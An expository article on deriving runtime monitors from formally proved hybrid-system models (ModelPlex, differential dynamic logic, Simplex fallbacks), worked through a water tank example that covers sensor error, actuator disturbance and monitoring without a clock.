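# Runtime monitoring of learned controllers when some state variables cannot be observed

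## Background: models, proofs and what a runtime monitor checks

A runtime monitor is a small program that runs beside a control system and checks at each step whether the system's behaviour still meets a given condition. If the check fails, a safe substitute action takes over. Engineers use these monitors in cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars, trains, aircraft and infusion pumps in which software controls a physical process. In one approach, the condition comes from a mathematical proof. An engineer models the machine and its surroundings, proves the model safe, and derives a formula that the running machine must satisfy for the proof to apply to it. But the formula uses the model's variables, and a real machine cannot measure all of them. It may have only a rough estimate of a nearby aircraft's speed, or no sensor for what its own brakes actually did in the last half-second.

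Such monitors are attractive for learned controllers because these controllers have no written rules for a reviewer to inspect. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward signal) turns sensor readings into actions through a large number of numerical weights. Unverifiable components were a problem before neural networks, too. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump has to be safe whatever the patient presses. One answer is to treat the unverifiable component as a black box and judge only its outputs. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, derive such a monitor for a network that drives a car on a highway.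 It compares values before and after each decision and uses no information from inside the network. The monitor in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), tested on a satellite rendezvous, also works without access to the controller. The black-box approach is convenient but not strictly necessary, since Prebet and colleagues also analyse the network itself, although this takes considerable computation. One advantage of the approach is that a retrained network with the same input and output variables can keep its old monitor.

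A runtime monitor for a physical system should detect danger while the controller can still prevent a violation of the safety requirement. Checking only the requirement itself, for instance that two cars stay at least one foot apart, can be good enough in ordinary software, where the program detects the violation, stops and raises an error. But in a physical system, as Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, nobody can turn back time and try something else. For example, a car that travels at 30 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. Ten metres from a stationary obstacle, the car still meets the one-foot requirement, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The monitor should therefore check that the car has enough distance to stop at its current speed, and calculating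 that distance requires a model of how the car moves.

### The water tank as a hybrid program

A hybrid program is a model that mixes discrete control decisions with continuous motion given by differential equations. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, explain the idea with a water tank, which is about as simple as such a system can get. (ModelPlex is their method for turning a proved hybrid program into a monitor formula.) The tank has capacity m and current level x. A controller reads the level, sets a flow f, positive for filling and negative for draining, and decides again after at most ε seconds. The whole model fits on a few lines, here with a comment beside each:

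```
( f := *;                    /* pick any flow */
  ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε);     /* go on only if it is within bounds */
  t := 0;                    /* reset the stopwatch */
  { x′ = f, t′ = 1           /* let water and time run */
    & x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε }        /* but no further than this */
)*                           /* start again */
```

The first statement, `f := *`, assigns an arbitrary real number to f. The question mark marks a test that discards every run where f lies outside the bounds. The lower bound is the most that the outlet can drain. The upper bound is the room left in the tank divided by the longest possible wait until the next decision. Then `t := 0` resets a stopwatch, and the part in braces lets time pass, with the level changing at rate f and the stopwatch at rate 1. The conditions after the `&` allow this to continue only while the level is not negative and the stopwatch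 has not passed ε, but it can stop at any earlier moment. The final star repeats the cycle any number of times, including none.

The program therefore represents a set of behaviours, one for every choice of flows and waiting times. It leaves out two effects found in a real tank, where the outflow depends on the water level and pipes disturb the flow. An earlier version in the same article caps the inflow at 1, the most that the inlet pipe can supply. The final version drops that cap, so in the model a nearly empty tank with a short ε can fill faster than any real pipe allows. This doesn't compromise safety, because the proof just covers some additional runs that never occur.

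The safety claim is a formula of differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for proving what holds after all runs, or after some run, of a hybrid program. With "tank" as an abbreviation for the program above, it is:

0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0 → [tank] (0 ≤ x ≤ m)

The formula means that if the level starts between empty and full, and the longest wait between decisions is positive, then the level is still between empty and full after every run of the tank program. The square brackets mean "after every run". The claim also covers the levels between two decisions, because a run may stop at any moment, and it has no time horizon, because the loop may repeat any number of times.

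Nobody can go through infinitely many runs one at a time, so the proof works by induction and needs an invariant: a condition that holds at the start, is preserved by every control cycle and implies safety. For the tank, 0 ≤ x ≤ m itself will do. It holds at the start by assumption, and it implies safety because it is the safety condition. What remains is one control cycle. Suppose the level is x₀ when the controller picks f. After t seconds, with t at most ε, the level is x₀ + f·t. If f is zero or negative, the level has not risen and is still at most m. If f is positive, then

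x₀ + f·t ≤ x₀ + f·ε ≤ x₀ + (m − x₀) = m,

where the second step uses the upper bound on f. The lower half of the claim, x ≥ 0, takes no work from the controller at all: the model has it as a fact of physics that a tank cannot hold less than nothing. (If the tank is empty and the controller still picks a negative flow, the motion in the model stops at once and no time passes.)

An example shows why the bound on f is needed. Suppose m is 1, ε is 2 seconds and the level is 0.6. The largest permitted inflow is then 0.2, which fills the tank to the brim if the controller waits the full two seconds. An inflow of 0.5 would fill it in 0.8 seconds. Because the level is still within the safe range when the controller chooses that inflow, a monitor that checks only the level would not detect the problem until the tank had overflowed.

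The tank's invariant is the same as its safety condition, which is unusual. A car ten metres from an obstacle has not collided with it, but may be moving too fast to stop, so "no collision" can be true at the start of a control cycle and false at the end. The car's invariant therefore has to be stronger, such as "enough room to brake".

### All runs and some run

dL has angle brackets as well as square brackets. The formula [α]φ is true when φ holds after all runs of the program α, and ⟨α⟩φ is true when φ holds after at least one run. Each can define the other, since some run ends in φ exactly when it is false that all runs end in not-φ. Proofs with square brackets establish, before the machine runs, that every run of the model is safe. Formulas with angle brackets express whether the machine's observed behavior matches some run of the model.

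Runtime monitors are needed because the program is only a model of the real tank, whose exact equations are unknown and will stay unknown. The control computer has a reading from before a step and one from after it, and it can check whether some run of the program leads from the first to the second. By convention, x stands for the value before the transition and x⁺, the next-state variable, for the value after it. In the tank with m = 1 and ε = 2, suppose the level is 0.5, the controller sets a flow of 0.2, and one second passes. A new level of 0.7 matches a run of the model, but 0.75 matches none. The inlet valve may be stuck slightly too far open, or the gauge or the clock may be off. The monitor cannot tell these causes apart, but it does not need to for the decision at hand, because in each case the safety proof no longer covers what the tank is doing.

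When every step passes, the steps together form one run of the model. The proof covers every run, so the level is safe at every reading. Mitsch and Platzer prove this for their monitors. They also point out that there are no data between readings, and that no monitor could guarantee anything if the real water could behave in any way between two samples. A guarantee for those moments, and for the next cycle, requires assuming a bound on how far the real water's behavior can deviate from the model.

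Monitoring the invariant gains nothing in the tank example, because the invariant is the same as the safety condition. In general, the proof no longer guarantees anything once the invariant is false, so an alarm raised at that point comes too late. An invariant also describes only what stays true in the model, so a tank with a leaking inlet can satisfy it for quite a while without behaving like the model.

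ModelPlex therefore derives formulas that check transitions (the next section covers the derivation). A controller monitor checks whether a control decision lies within the bounds of the model before the command reaches the valves. A model monitor checks the whole observed step, including the physical motion. In a simulation by Mitsch and Platzer, with m = 1 and a decision every two seconds, each monitor caught a problem that the other could not have caught in time. At second 4, the controller chose an inflow too large for the remaining room. The controller monitor rejected it immediately, and the substitute action drained the tank. Between seconds 12 and 14, an extra inflow of 1/20, absent from the model, ran into the tank. The controller monitor raised no alarm because the commanded flow was within bounds. The model monitor raised one at second 14, when the level was 0.1 higher than the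 model allowed. The disturbance was small enough for the substitute action to keep the level in range, but with a larger one the tank might have overflowed before the reading at second 14.

### Control envelopes, fallbacks and the Simplex arrangement

The first two lines of the tank program form a control envelope, a nondeterministic model that permits every control action proved safe instead of describing one particular controller. Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately simple car model. The controller sets the velocity v directly, at least every T seconds, and must keep the position p above zero. The envelope permits any v with p + T·v > 0. At position 10 with T = 2, that means any velocity above −5.

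One proof about an envelope covers every controller that stays inside it. In the tank example, the proof covers a cautious controller that fills at half the permitted rate and one that decides more often than every ε seconds, but not one that decides less often. It also covers a neural network on the steps where its output falls within the bounds. A wide envelope is worth the extra proof effort because a narrow one, though equally safe, leads the monitor to override the network on many steps where its choice would have been safe.

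When a decision falls outside the envelope, a fallback controller known to be safe takes over. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) define a fallback controller as any program whose every action passes the controller monitor. In the tank, f = 0 qualifies whenever the level is at most m. The computer can replace a bad command with the fallback's before it has any physical effect, and they prove that doing so preserves the invariant. A mismatch between the model and the physics is harder to handle, because it shows up in the readings only after it has happened. Their theorem for this case covers a fallback that acts at the start of the offending step, before a monitor could detect the mismatch from the next reading. Real systems use safety margins to allow for this delay.

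Simplex is an arrangement in which a switch selects between an untrusted controller and a trusted one. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) traces it to work by Seto, Sha and co-workers and notes later extensions to neural controllers. Sha explains the principle with two sorting programs, a slow one that has a correctness proof and a fast one that does not. The fast program runs first but can only rearrange the items. A quick check then tests whether the list is in order, and the slow program runs if the check fails or the fast program runs out of time. The output is therefore correct even if the fast program is faulty.

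Control commands are harder to check than sorted output, since there may be no way to tell whether a single command is "correct". Sha instead checks whether the simple controller could still handle the state that the command would produce, and accepts the command only if so. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions where the secondary controller is stable.

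The trusted controller usually takes the most work. In *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, Mehmood, Bak and colleagues (2021) start from the same switch between an advanced controller and a baseline. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, their method does not need a baseline verified in advance, because it decides at runtime whether to switch. ModelPlex keeps the proof and adds a monitor that checks whether the physical system complies with its model. Mitsch and Platzer object that several earlier approaches assume this compliance.

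### Variables the running system cannot read

All of this assumes that the switch can evaluate its condition. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, which deals with learned control in mobile radio networks, focuses on whether the monitor can decide anything when its measurements are corrupt. Problems much milder than an attack raise the same question. To check one step of the tank, the monitor needs the level x, the flow f and the elapsed time t. Each of these can be an unobservable variable, one whose true value the running system cannot read, though they are unobservable in different ways.

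The level is typically measured with error. The sensor uncertainty, Δ, is the largest assumed difference between the gauge's reading and the true level. The controller can allow for this error by planning for the fullest tank consistent with the reading. If the gauge reads 0.6 and Δ is 0.05, the true level may be as high as 0.65, and the largest safe inflow over two seconds drops from 0.2 to 0.175. The calculation no longer guarantees safety if a faulty gauge is off by 0.3, so Mitsch and Platzer assume that sensors meet their specification.

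Without a flow meter, the computer has a record of the flow it commanded but not of the actual flow, which may differ slightly because of a worn valve. This difference between a commanded action and its physical effect is the actuator disturbance. Wheel slip causes the same kind of difference in a car's acceleration. The actual flow can still be inferred afterwards from the tank's level. If the level rose by 0.2 in one second, the average flow was 0.2, whatever the command was. Mitsch and Platzer note that a car, similarly, can estimate how far its acceleration was off only after the fact, from the change in speed. A monitor can therefore check whether any flow allowed by the assumed disturbance would account for the observed levels.

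Finally, the tank program includes a clock, t, which doesn't represent any property of the water or pipes. The model uses it to express that the controller acts at least every ε seconds. The derived formula also mentions t, but the software that runs the valves may have no such variable. The highway model of Prebet and colleagues has two such clocks, which their neural network neither receives nor sets. Even if every physical quantity is known exactly, the formula can't be evaluated directly unless the surrounding program stores the clock's value. The remedy is to prove that a version without the clock is equivalent under stated assumptions about that program.

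Which group a variable belongs to depends on the installation as much as on the model. For example, if the pipe has a flow meter, the flow can be measured, with some error. If the control computer stores a timestamp at each decision, the stopwatch can also be read, up to the drift of the computer's clock.

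## A water tank: deriving a monitor from a proved model

To check a control cycle, the tank's computer has to decide whether any run of the model leads from the previous reading to the current one. The model allows infinitely many runs, so the computer can't try them all. Mitsch and Platzer do most of the work in advance. They write the question as a formula of dL, with symbols in place of the readings, and use the axioms of the logic to simplify it until it contains only arithmetic and no program. While the tank is running, the computer only has to insert the numbers.

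### A program without physics

The method is easier to follow on a program in which nothing moves. In an appendix to their 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer use this one:

```
a := a + 1  ∪  (b := *; ?b ≤ 3)
```

The symbol ∪ stands for a choice. A run either adds 1 to a and leaves b alone, or gives b any value up to 3 and leaves a alone. Suppose the computer has recorded a and b before a step and a⁺ and b⁺ after it. In dL, the claim that some run explains the step is:

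⟨a := a + 1 ∪ (b := *; ?b ≤ 3)⟩ (a⁺ = a ∧ b⁺ = b)

The last parentheses describe the end of the run, so a and b there mean the values the program has produced. The program never changes a⁺ and b⁺, which stand for the recorded numbers. A formula of this shape is true exactly when some run links the two recorded states, provided the states agree on every variable the program doesn't write.

The axiom for choice splits the formula in two, because a run of the whole program is a run of one side or the other:

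⟨a := a + 1⟩ (a⁺ = a ∧ b⁺ = b) ∨ ⟨b := *; ?b ≤ 3⟩ (a⁺ = a ∧ b⁺ = b)

On the left, the axiom for assignment replaces a with a + 1, which gives a⁺ = a + 1 ∧ b⁺ = b. On the right, the program may pick any value for b, so the axiom for arbitrary assignment turns `b := *` into "there is a b". The axiom for tests turns `?b ≤ 3` into an ordinary condition. The right side now means that there is a b with b ≤ 3, a⁺ = a and b⁺ = b. Only b⁺ itself can be that b, so "there is" can go, and what remains is a⁺ = a ∧ b⁺ ≤ 3. The monitor is therefore:

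(a⁺ = a + 1 ∧ b⁺ = b) ∨ (a⁺ = a ∧ b⁺ ≤ 3)

Suppose a is 2 and b is 3 before the step. The monitor accepts a⁺ = 3 and b⁺ = 3, because a has grown by 1 and b is unchanged. It rejects a⁺ = 2 and b⁺ = 4, because a has not grown and 4 is more than 3.

### The same steps for the tank

With "tank" again as an abbreviation for the whole program, the starting formula is:

⟨tank⟩ (x⁺ = x ∧ f⁺ = f ∧ t⁺ = t)

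This formula can't be proved, because it is false for most pairs of readings. ModelPlex still attempts a proof, discards the conditions that hold for all numbers, and uses the arithmetic it can't prove as the monitor. In effect, the computer finishes the proof at runtime, for one pair of readings at a time.

ModelPlex first drops the star, so that the formula describes a single control cycle. (The next subsection explains why this is allowed.) The arbitrary choice of flow becomes "there is an f", the test becomes a condition on f, and `t := 0` sets the stopwatch to zero. The differential equation is the only part with no counterpart in the small program. Its solution is a level of x + f·s after s seconds, and the prover checks separately that this solution is correct. The motion can end in the recorded state if it can last for some time T, stay within its limits throughout, and have the recorded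 values at the end:

```
there is an f with −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε
and a T ≥ 0 such that
    x + f·s ≥ 0 and s ≤ ε, for every s from 0 to T,
    and x⁺ = x + f·T, f⁺ = f, t⁺ = T
```

The last line gives away both unknowns: f has to be f⁺ and T has to be t⁺. That leaves "for every s", which quantifier elimination removes. The level changes in a straight line, so if it is not negative at either end of the cycle, it is not negative in between. (Other models leave quantifiers that take much more effort to remove.) The result is:

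```
  −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε        /* the flow was within bounds */
∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺             /* the level moved as the flow implies */
∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x + f⁺·t⁺ ≥ 0      /* it was never below empty */
∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε                 /* the cycle was not too long */
```

An engineer could write the formula for a model this small by hand, but the axioms rule out two easy mistakes that Mitsch and Platzer point out. One is to require t⁺ = 0 because the program contains `t := 0`, even though the stopwatch keeps running after the reset. The other is to check x ≥ 0 only at the end of the cycle, when the condition has to hold from the beginning.

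For a tank with m = 1 and ε = 2 that starts the cycle at a level of 0.6, the monitor permits a flow of at most 0.2.

| Flow f⁺ | Time t⁺ | New level x⁺ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2 | 0.9 | accepted |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 | rejected: the flow is above 0.2 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0.95 | rejected: the level should be 0.9 |
| 0.15 | 2.2 | 0.93 | rejected: the cycle took more than 2 seconds |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.15 | rejected: the level is below empty |

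The tank has not overflowed in any of these rows. A rejection means only that the safety proof doesn't cover the step, and some rejected steps are harmless. For example, if the tank is empty and the drain stays open for a second with f⁺ = −1, the real level stays at 0. The monitor still raises an alarm, because the formula requires a level of −1 and also excludes it.

The equation for the level is also too strict for real readings. Even the accepted row can fail on an ordinary computer, which computes 0.6 + 0.15·2 as 0.8999999999999999 instead of 0.9. Mitsch and Platzer handle rounding with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and accepts a comparison only if it holds for every value in between. This is safe but makes the monitor even stricter. A real gauge and valve also have errors far larger than rounding errors.

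The remedy is to put the expected errors into the model before deriving the monitor. In Mitsch and Platzer's second tank model, the gauge may be off by u, the actual inflow may be up to d times the commanded one, and the controller's clock may lose up to a fraction c of real time. The upper bound on the flow becomes

(m − x̂ − u)·(1 − c)/(d·ε),

where x̂ is the measured level. With a reading of 0.6, u = 0.05, d = 1.1 and c = 0.1, the largest permitted flow falls from 0.2 to about 0.143. In the worst case the true level is 0.65, the water flows in at about 0.158, and the two seconds on the clock are really 2.22 seconds, so the tank ends up exactly full. The monitor for this model no longer requires one particular level. It accepts a step if some average inflow and some average clock speed within the assumed limits would explain the readings. An average is enough, because any state that the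 model reaches with a constant error is also one that it can reach with a fluctuating error.

### Why one cycle is enough

The tank program repeats its cycle any number of times, but the derivation kept only one repetition. This is allowed because any state the program can reach in one cycle is also a state it can reach in some number of cycles. Proving that a loop can reach a given state normally requires induction on the number of repetitions, and considering a single cycle avoids that.

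The converse doesn't hold, so the one-cycle monitor is stricter than the full formula. Suppose the computer misses a reading. The level starts at 0.5, the flow is 0.1 for two seconds and then −0.1 for one second, and the next recorded level is 0.6. The model allows this change over two cycles. But the monitor uses only the last flow and the last stopwatch value, so it calculates an expected level of 0.4 and raises an alarm. A missed reading can therefore cause an unnecessary fallback, but it can't make the monitor accept a step that the model doesn't allow.

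The computer can cover a long run by checking every cycle, because each cycle that passes extends the run checked so far. Mitsch and Platzer proved this for the 2014 version of the method.

The correctness theorem for the model monitor follows from this. In the 2016 version, Mitsch and Platzer assume that the model has been proved safe, that the system starts in a state satisfying the proof's initial condition, that every pair of consecutive readings passes the monitor, and that everything the model treats as constant stays constant. The safety condition and the invariant then hold at every reading.

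The monitor's guarantee holds only if the level starts at or below m. The formula leaves out the condition x⁺ ≤ m because, from such a start, the permitted flows can't raise the level above m. But suppose the capacity is 1 and the level, in a tank with a tall rim, is already 1.2. The upper bound on the flow is then −0.1. If the controller drains at that rate for one second, the level falls to 1.1 and the monitor accepts the step, even though both levels are above the limit. The engineer therefore has to check the initial condition separately, when the system is switched on.

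The assumption about constants concerns m and ε, which the program never writes. If these might change, the engineer can add a check such as ε⁺ = ε to the monitor. Quantities that appear in neither the model nor the safety condition, such as the water's temperature, may change freely.

### Three monitors for three moments

The formula derived above is the model monitor, which can check a decision only after the water level has changed. Mitsch and Platzer derive the controller monitor from the same starting formula.

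They get it by leaving out the physical motion. A differential equation in a hybrid program may run for any length of time, including zero, so the model can pass straight through the motion as long as its limits hold at the outset. For the tank, this leaves:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x ≥ 0

The correctness theorem for this monitor assumes that the invariant holds when the controller decides, which the model monitor has just established. It also assumes that the controller changes only what the controller part of the model may change, in this case the flow. If the check passes, the decision lies inside the control envelope, the invariant still holds, and the model's motion can continue from there. The theorem does not cover how the real water behaves. In a 2014 talk, Mitsch and Platzer described the controller monitor as enough for safety "in perfect environments".

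The prediction monitor is for imperfect ones. It too runs before the valves move, and it asks whether the decision would still be safe if the physics deviated from the model by a limited amount. Its formula uses both kinds of brackets:

⟨controller⟩ (the decision matches ∧ the limits hold ∧ [disturbed motion] invariant)

At least one run of the controller model has to match the decision, and the invariant has to hold after every run of the disturbed motion. For the tank, let δ be the largest difference between the actual and the commanded flow. In the worst case, an extra inflow of δ lasts the full ε seconds, so the upper bound on the commanded flow becomes (m − x)/ε − δ.

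With a level of 0.6, m = 1, ε = 2 and δ = 0.05, the largest permitted flow is 0.15 instead of 0.2. In the worst case, a flow of 0.15 fills the tank exactly. The controller monitor accepts a flow of 0.2, but the prediction monitor rejects it because the extra inflow would bring the level to 1.1 after two seconds.

| Monitor | What it reads in the tank | When it runs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
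| Model monitor | previous level; current level, flow and stopwatch | start of a cycle, before the controller decides | the last cycle fits the model, so the invariant holds now |
| Controller monitor | current level and proposed flow | after the decision, before the valves move | the decision is inside the envelope, so the tank stays safe if the water follows the model |
| Prediction monitor | current level and proposed flow, with a fixed bound δ | after the decision, before the valves move | the invariant holds for up to ε seconds if the deviation stays within δ |

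According to Mitsch and Platzer, frequent alarms from the model monitor are also a sign that the model needs revision.

### What a fallback can still save

An alarm is useful only if the fallback controller can still do something about the problem. Mitsch and Platzer's two fallback theorems both assume that the invariant holds at the start, but their guarantees differ.

When the fallback replaces a bad decision, the invariant holds in every state that the modelled physics can reach afterwards. For example, if the level is 0.6 and a neural network outputs a flow of 0.5, the computer sends 0 to the valves instead, and the level in the model stays at 0.6.

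For a physical deviation, the theorem guarantees only that the invariant would still have held if the fallback had acted at the start of the failing cycle, before the alarm.

Suppose the level is 0.9, again with m = 1 and ε = 2. The controller picks the largest permitted flow, 0.05, which should fill the tank in exactly two seconds. But a leaking inlet valve lets in another 0.05, so the level rises at 0.1 per second. The tank is full after one second and overflows during the next. The controller monitor accepts the chosen flow because it is permitted, and the model monitor raises the alarm one second too late. The invariant is false by then, so neither theorem guarantees anything about what the fallback can achieve.

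An earlier fallback might not have helped for long, either. Both theorems assume that the physics follows the model after the fallback takes over. In the model, a flow of 0 holds the level at 0.9, but in the leaking tank the level still reaches 1 after two seconds and keeps rising.

The prediction monitor closes this gap if the leak is within its bound. With δ = 0.05, it permits no inflow at a level of 0.9, and the leak then fills the tank only to the brim. At a level of 1, it rejects even a flow of 0 and requires the controller to drain at 0.05 or faster. When the model monitor later detects the leak, the tank is still within its limits, so the fallback starts from a safe state. The fallback must also meet the stricter bound, because closing the valves isn't enough when the tank is full and water is leaking in.

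The tank can still overflow before any monitor reacts if the leak is larger than δ or the next decision comes after more than ε seconds. The engineer has to choose δ in advance, because checking the readings cannot replace a bound on the leak. Without a bound, the monitors still detect deviations at each reading, but the fallback can only limit the damage.

### Monitors for five models

Mitsch and Platzer prove that an algorithm can always derive the monitors from a model if each cycle consists of a control decision followed by motion, with no loops inside the cycle, and if the differential equations have solutions that the prover can use. For the prediction monitor, the disturbance must also be a constant added to or subtracted from the rate of change.

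They tested the method on the tank and on four models from earlier projects: adaptive cruise control, a speed-limit controller for motorways, the European train control system, and a ground robot that avoids obstacles. The 2014 method split the proof into many branches that repeated almost the same conditions. An unverified external program then simplified the result, so the prover had to check the monitor again. For cruise control, this check took more than 75 times as long as deriving the monitor. The 2016 method rewrites a single formula in place and proves each step as it goes, so it needs neither the external program nor the second check.

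The table gives the size of each model (variables and other symbols), the length of its safety proof, and the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in the monitors.

| Model | Symbols | Steps in safety proof | Controller monitor, 2014 method | Controller monitor, 2016 method | Model monitor, 2014 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 5 | 38 | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Cruise control | 11 | 969 | 84 | 78 | 1,111 |
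| Speed limit | 9 | 410 | 2,452 | 163 | 19,850 |
| Train control | 16 | 193 | 153 | not reported | not reported |
| Ground robot | 14 | 3,350 | 121 | 108 | not reported |

The size of a model is a poor predictor of the size of its monitor. The speed-limit model has fewer symbols than the robot model, but under the older method its controller monitor was about 20 times as large. Much of that size was repetition, since the newer method expresses the same check with 163 operators. In their 2014 talk, Mitsch and Platzer put monitor sizes at 20 to 150 operations. That range is roughly right for four of the five controller monitors in the table, but far too low for the speed-limit controller monitor and the larger model monitors.

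Even a long formula is quick to evaluate, because the time to insert numbers grows in proportion to the formula's length and the slow step, quantifier elimination, happens before the system runs. The human effort of preparing the monitor was a bigger obstacle. The older method took 335 manual proof steps to produce the model monitor for the speed-limit controller, while the newer method needed none for any of its monitors.

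However, it did not produce all of them, because the new prover, KeYmaera X, could not yet handle every kind of differential equation inside angle brackets. The only model monitor from the 2016 method is therefore the tank's, and at 58 operators it is larger than the older version. The only prediction monitor is also for the tank. It has 43 operators and comes from the older method. The evaluation is therefore strongest for controller monitors, which rely on the physics following the model. The article's only test of monitors in operation was on the simulated tank.

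## The water tank without a clock: monitoring when elapsed time is not measured

The tank's model monitor uses the stopwatch value t⁺ in two conditions, x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ and t⁺ ≤ ε. A small control computer has no value for t⁺ if it runs its control task whenever the operating system starts it and doesn't record the time.

The correctness theorem for the model monitor doesn't cover this case. Mitsch and Platzer require a reading of every variable that the program writes, and the tank program writes t. A monitor without a clock therefore needs its own derivation and safety argument.

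### From one expected level to a range

The derivation starts from almost the same formula as before, except that the run only has to end with the recorded level and flow:

⟨tank⟩ (x⁺ = x ∧ f⁺ = f)

The steps are also the same, but the condition t⁺ = T, which settled the unknown duration of the motion, is now missing. T therefore stays in the formula:

```
  −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε        /* the flow was within bounds */
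∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0             /* the level was never below empty */
∧ there is a T from 0 to ε
  with x⁺ = x + f⁺·T         /* some permitted time explains the level */
```

Quantifier elimination removes T. As T goes from 0 to ε, f⁺·T goes from 0 to f⁺·ε, so a suitable T exists exactly when the change in level lies between 0 and f⁺·ε. Which of these bounds is larger depends on the sign of the flow.

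| Flow f⁺ | New levels that the monitor accepts |
|---|---|
| positive | from x to x + f⁺·ε |
| zero | only x |
| negative | from x + f⁺·ε (or from 0, if that is higher) to x |

Suppose the capacity m is 10, the level is 5 and ε is 0.5 seconds. The controller may choose any inflow up to 10, and it chooses 2. The monitor with a clock accepts only one level for each elapsed time, such as 6 after the full half-second. The monitor without a clock accepts every level from 5 to 6.

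If a worn valve delivers 1 instead of 2, the level after half a second is 5.5. The monitor with a clock rejects this reading, but the one without a clock accepts it because the correct flow would have produced the same level in a quarter of a second. If the computer is also late and takes the next reading after a full second, the worn valve has raised the level to 6. The monitor without a clock accepts this too, because the delay offsets the low flow and the level matches what a correct valve would produce in half a second.

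| Real flow | Real time | New level | With a clock | Without a clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | accepted | accepted |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | rejected | accepted |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | rejected | rejected |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | rejected | accepted |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.5 | rejected | rejected |
| 4 | 0.2 | 5.8 | rejected | accepted |

Without a clock, the monitor limits only the product of real flow and real time, which must lie between 0 and 1 in this example. But when the valves are closed for a flow of 0, the monitor accepts only an unchanged level, so it detects a leak however long the cycle was. An engineer who distrusts the inlet valve can therefore test it by closing it for a cycle.

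A worn valve lets in too little water, which can't make the tank overflow, so failing to detect it is not dangerous in itself. Mitsch and Platzer's second tank model, which includes gauge and valve errors, allows the inflow to fall short of the command by any amount. The dangerous fault is the late reading, and the worn valve keeps the monitor from detecting it. Suppose the controller commands the largest permitted inflow, 10, the valve delivers half of that, and each cycle takes a full second. The level rises from 5 to 10, and the monitor accepts the step. If someone then repairs the valve, the same command from level 5 fills the tank in half a second, and the tank overflows for another half-second before the next reading.

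### When safety survives

The monitor without a clock accepts these faulty steps, but it still guarantees that the level is safe at every accepted reading. This is because the safety proof already covers the accepted levels, with x + f⁺·ε as the worst case.

Mitsch and Platzer prove a general version for a hidden variable that represents an actuator's real effect. Their proof does not depend on what the hidden variable means, so it also applies to the stopwatch. If the monitor accepts a level of 5.5, some duration would produce that level, in this case 0.25 seconds. The model therefore has a run that ends with a level of 5.5, a flow of 2 and a stopwatch value of 0.25. The safety proof covers all runs of the model, so the invariant, 0 ≤ x ≤ m, holds at the end of this one. The real tank has the same level and commanded flow, and only the elapsed time differs. Since the invariant doesn't involve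 the stopwatch, it also holds for the real tank.

Crucially, the last step requires that the invariant not mention the hidden variable. The hidden variable's value at the start of the cycle must not matter either. In the tank program it doesn't, because `t := 0` overwrites it before anything uses it.

This guarantee covers the water level at the time of the reading, but the safety of the next cycle depends on ε. The controller's upper bound on the flow, (m − x)/ε, is safe only if the next decision comes within ε seconds. A monitor with a clock checks after each cycle whether it did. Without a clock, the monitor's formula still contains ε, but the monitor can't compare it with the actual length of the cycle. The bound then depends on the scheduler, the part of the operating system that decides when each program runs. The engineer must either show that the scheduler starts the control task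 at least every half-second, even under the heaviest load, or install a separate hardware timer that closes the valves when the task is late. The monitor for the neural network on the highway depends similarly on its surrounding program.

A clock in the monitor would not remove the need for this assumption, because the monitor can report a late cycle only after the cycle ends. But with a clock, the monitor can detect frequent late cycles early, while the flows are still small and the delay does no harm.

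### Readings between two decisions

In the tank program, the controller makes a new decision at every reading, taking the current level into account. The time left in the old cycle then no longer matters, so the invariant can omit the stopwatch.

Suppose the level is 5 and the controller commands a flow of 10, but the valve delivers 20. After 0.2 seconds the level is 9. The monitor without a clock accepts this, because a flow of 10 would have given the same level after 0.4 seconds. If the controller chooses a new flow at this point, it may choose an inflow of at most 2, so the tank stays safe as long as the valve works correctly from then on.

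But many systems take readings more often than they make decisions. If the reading at 0.2 seconds is only a check, the command stays at 10 for another 0.3 seconds. The condition 0 ≤ x ≤ m is then too weak as an invariant, because a level of 9 satisfies it although the tank is about to overflow. The invariant also has to count the water that will flow in before the next decision:

x + f·(ε − t) ≤ m

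Immediately after a decision, t is 0, so this is the same as the upper bound on the flow. While the tank fills, x grows exactly as fast as f·(ε − t) shrinks, so their sum stays constant in the model.

This invariant depends on the stopwatch, so the argument from the previous subsection fails. In the run the monitor uses as an explanation, 0.4 seconds have passed and 0.1 seconds remain, so the sum is 9 + 10·0.1 = 10 and the invariant just holds. In the real tank, 0.3 seconds remain and the sum is 9 + 10·0.3 = 12. Even if the valve immediately returns to the commanded flow, more water flows in than the tank can hold. A monitor with a clock would have predicted a level of 7 at this reading and raised an alarm in time for closing the valve to prevent the overflow.

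The remedy is to require the invariant for every possible time. This is a contraction, which Mitsch and Platzer use for noisy measurements. Since the computer has no measurement of the time at all, every value from 0 to ε is possible. For a positive flow, the worst case is that the cycle has only just begun, which gives:

x + f·ε ≤ m

The computer can check this without a clock. With a level of 9 and a flow of 10, the left side is 14, so the check fails and the fallback controller takes over.

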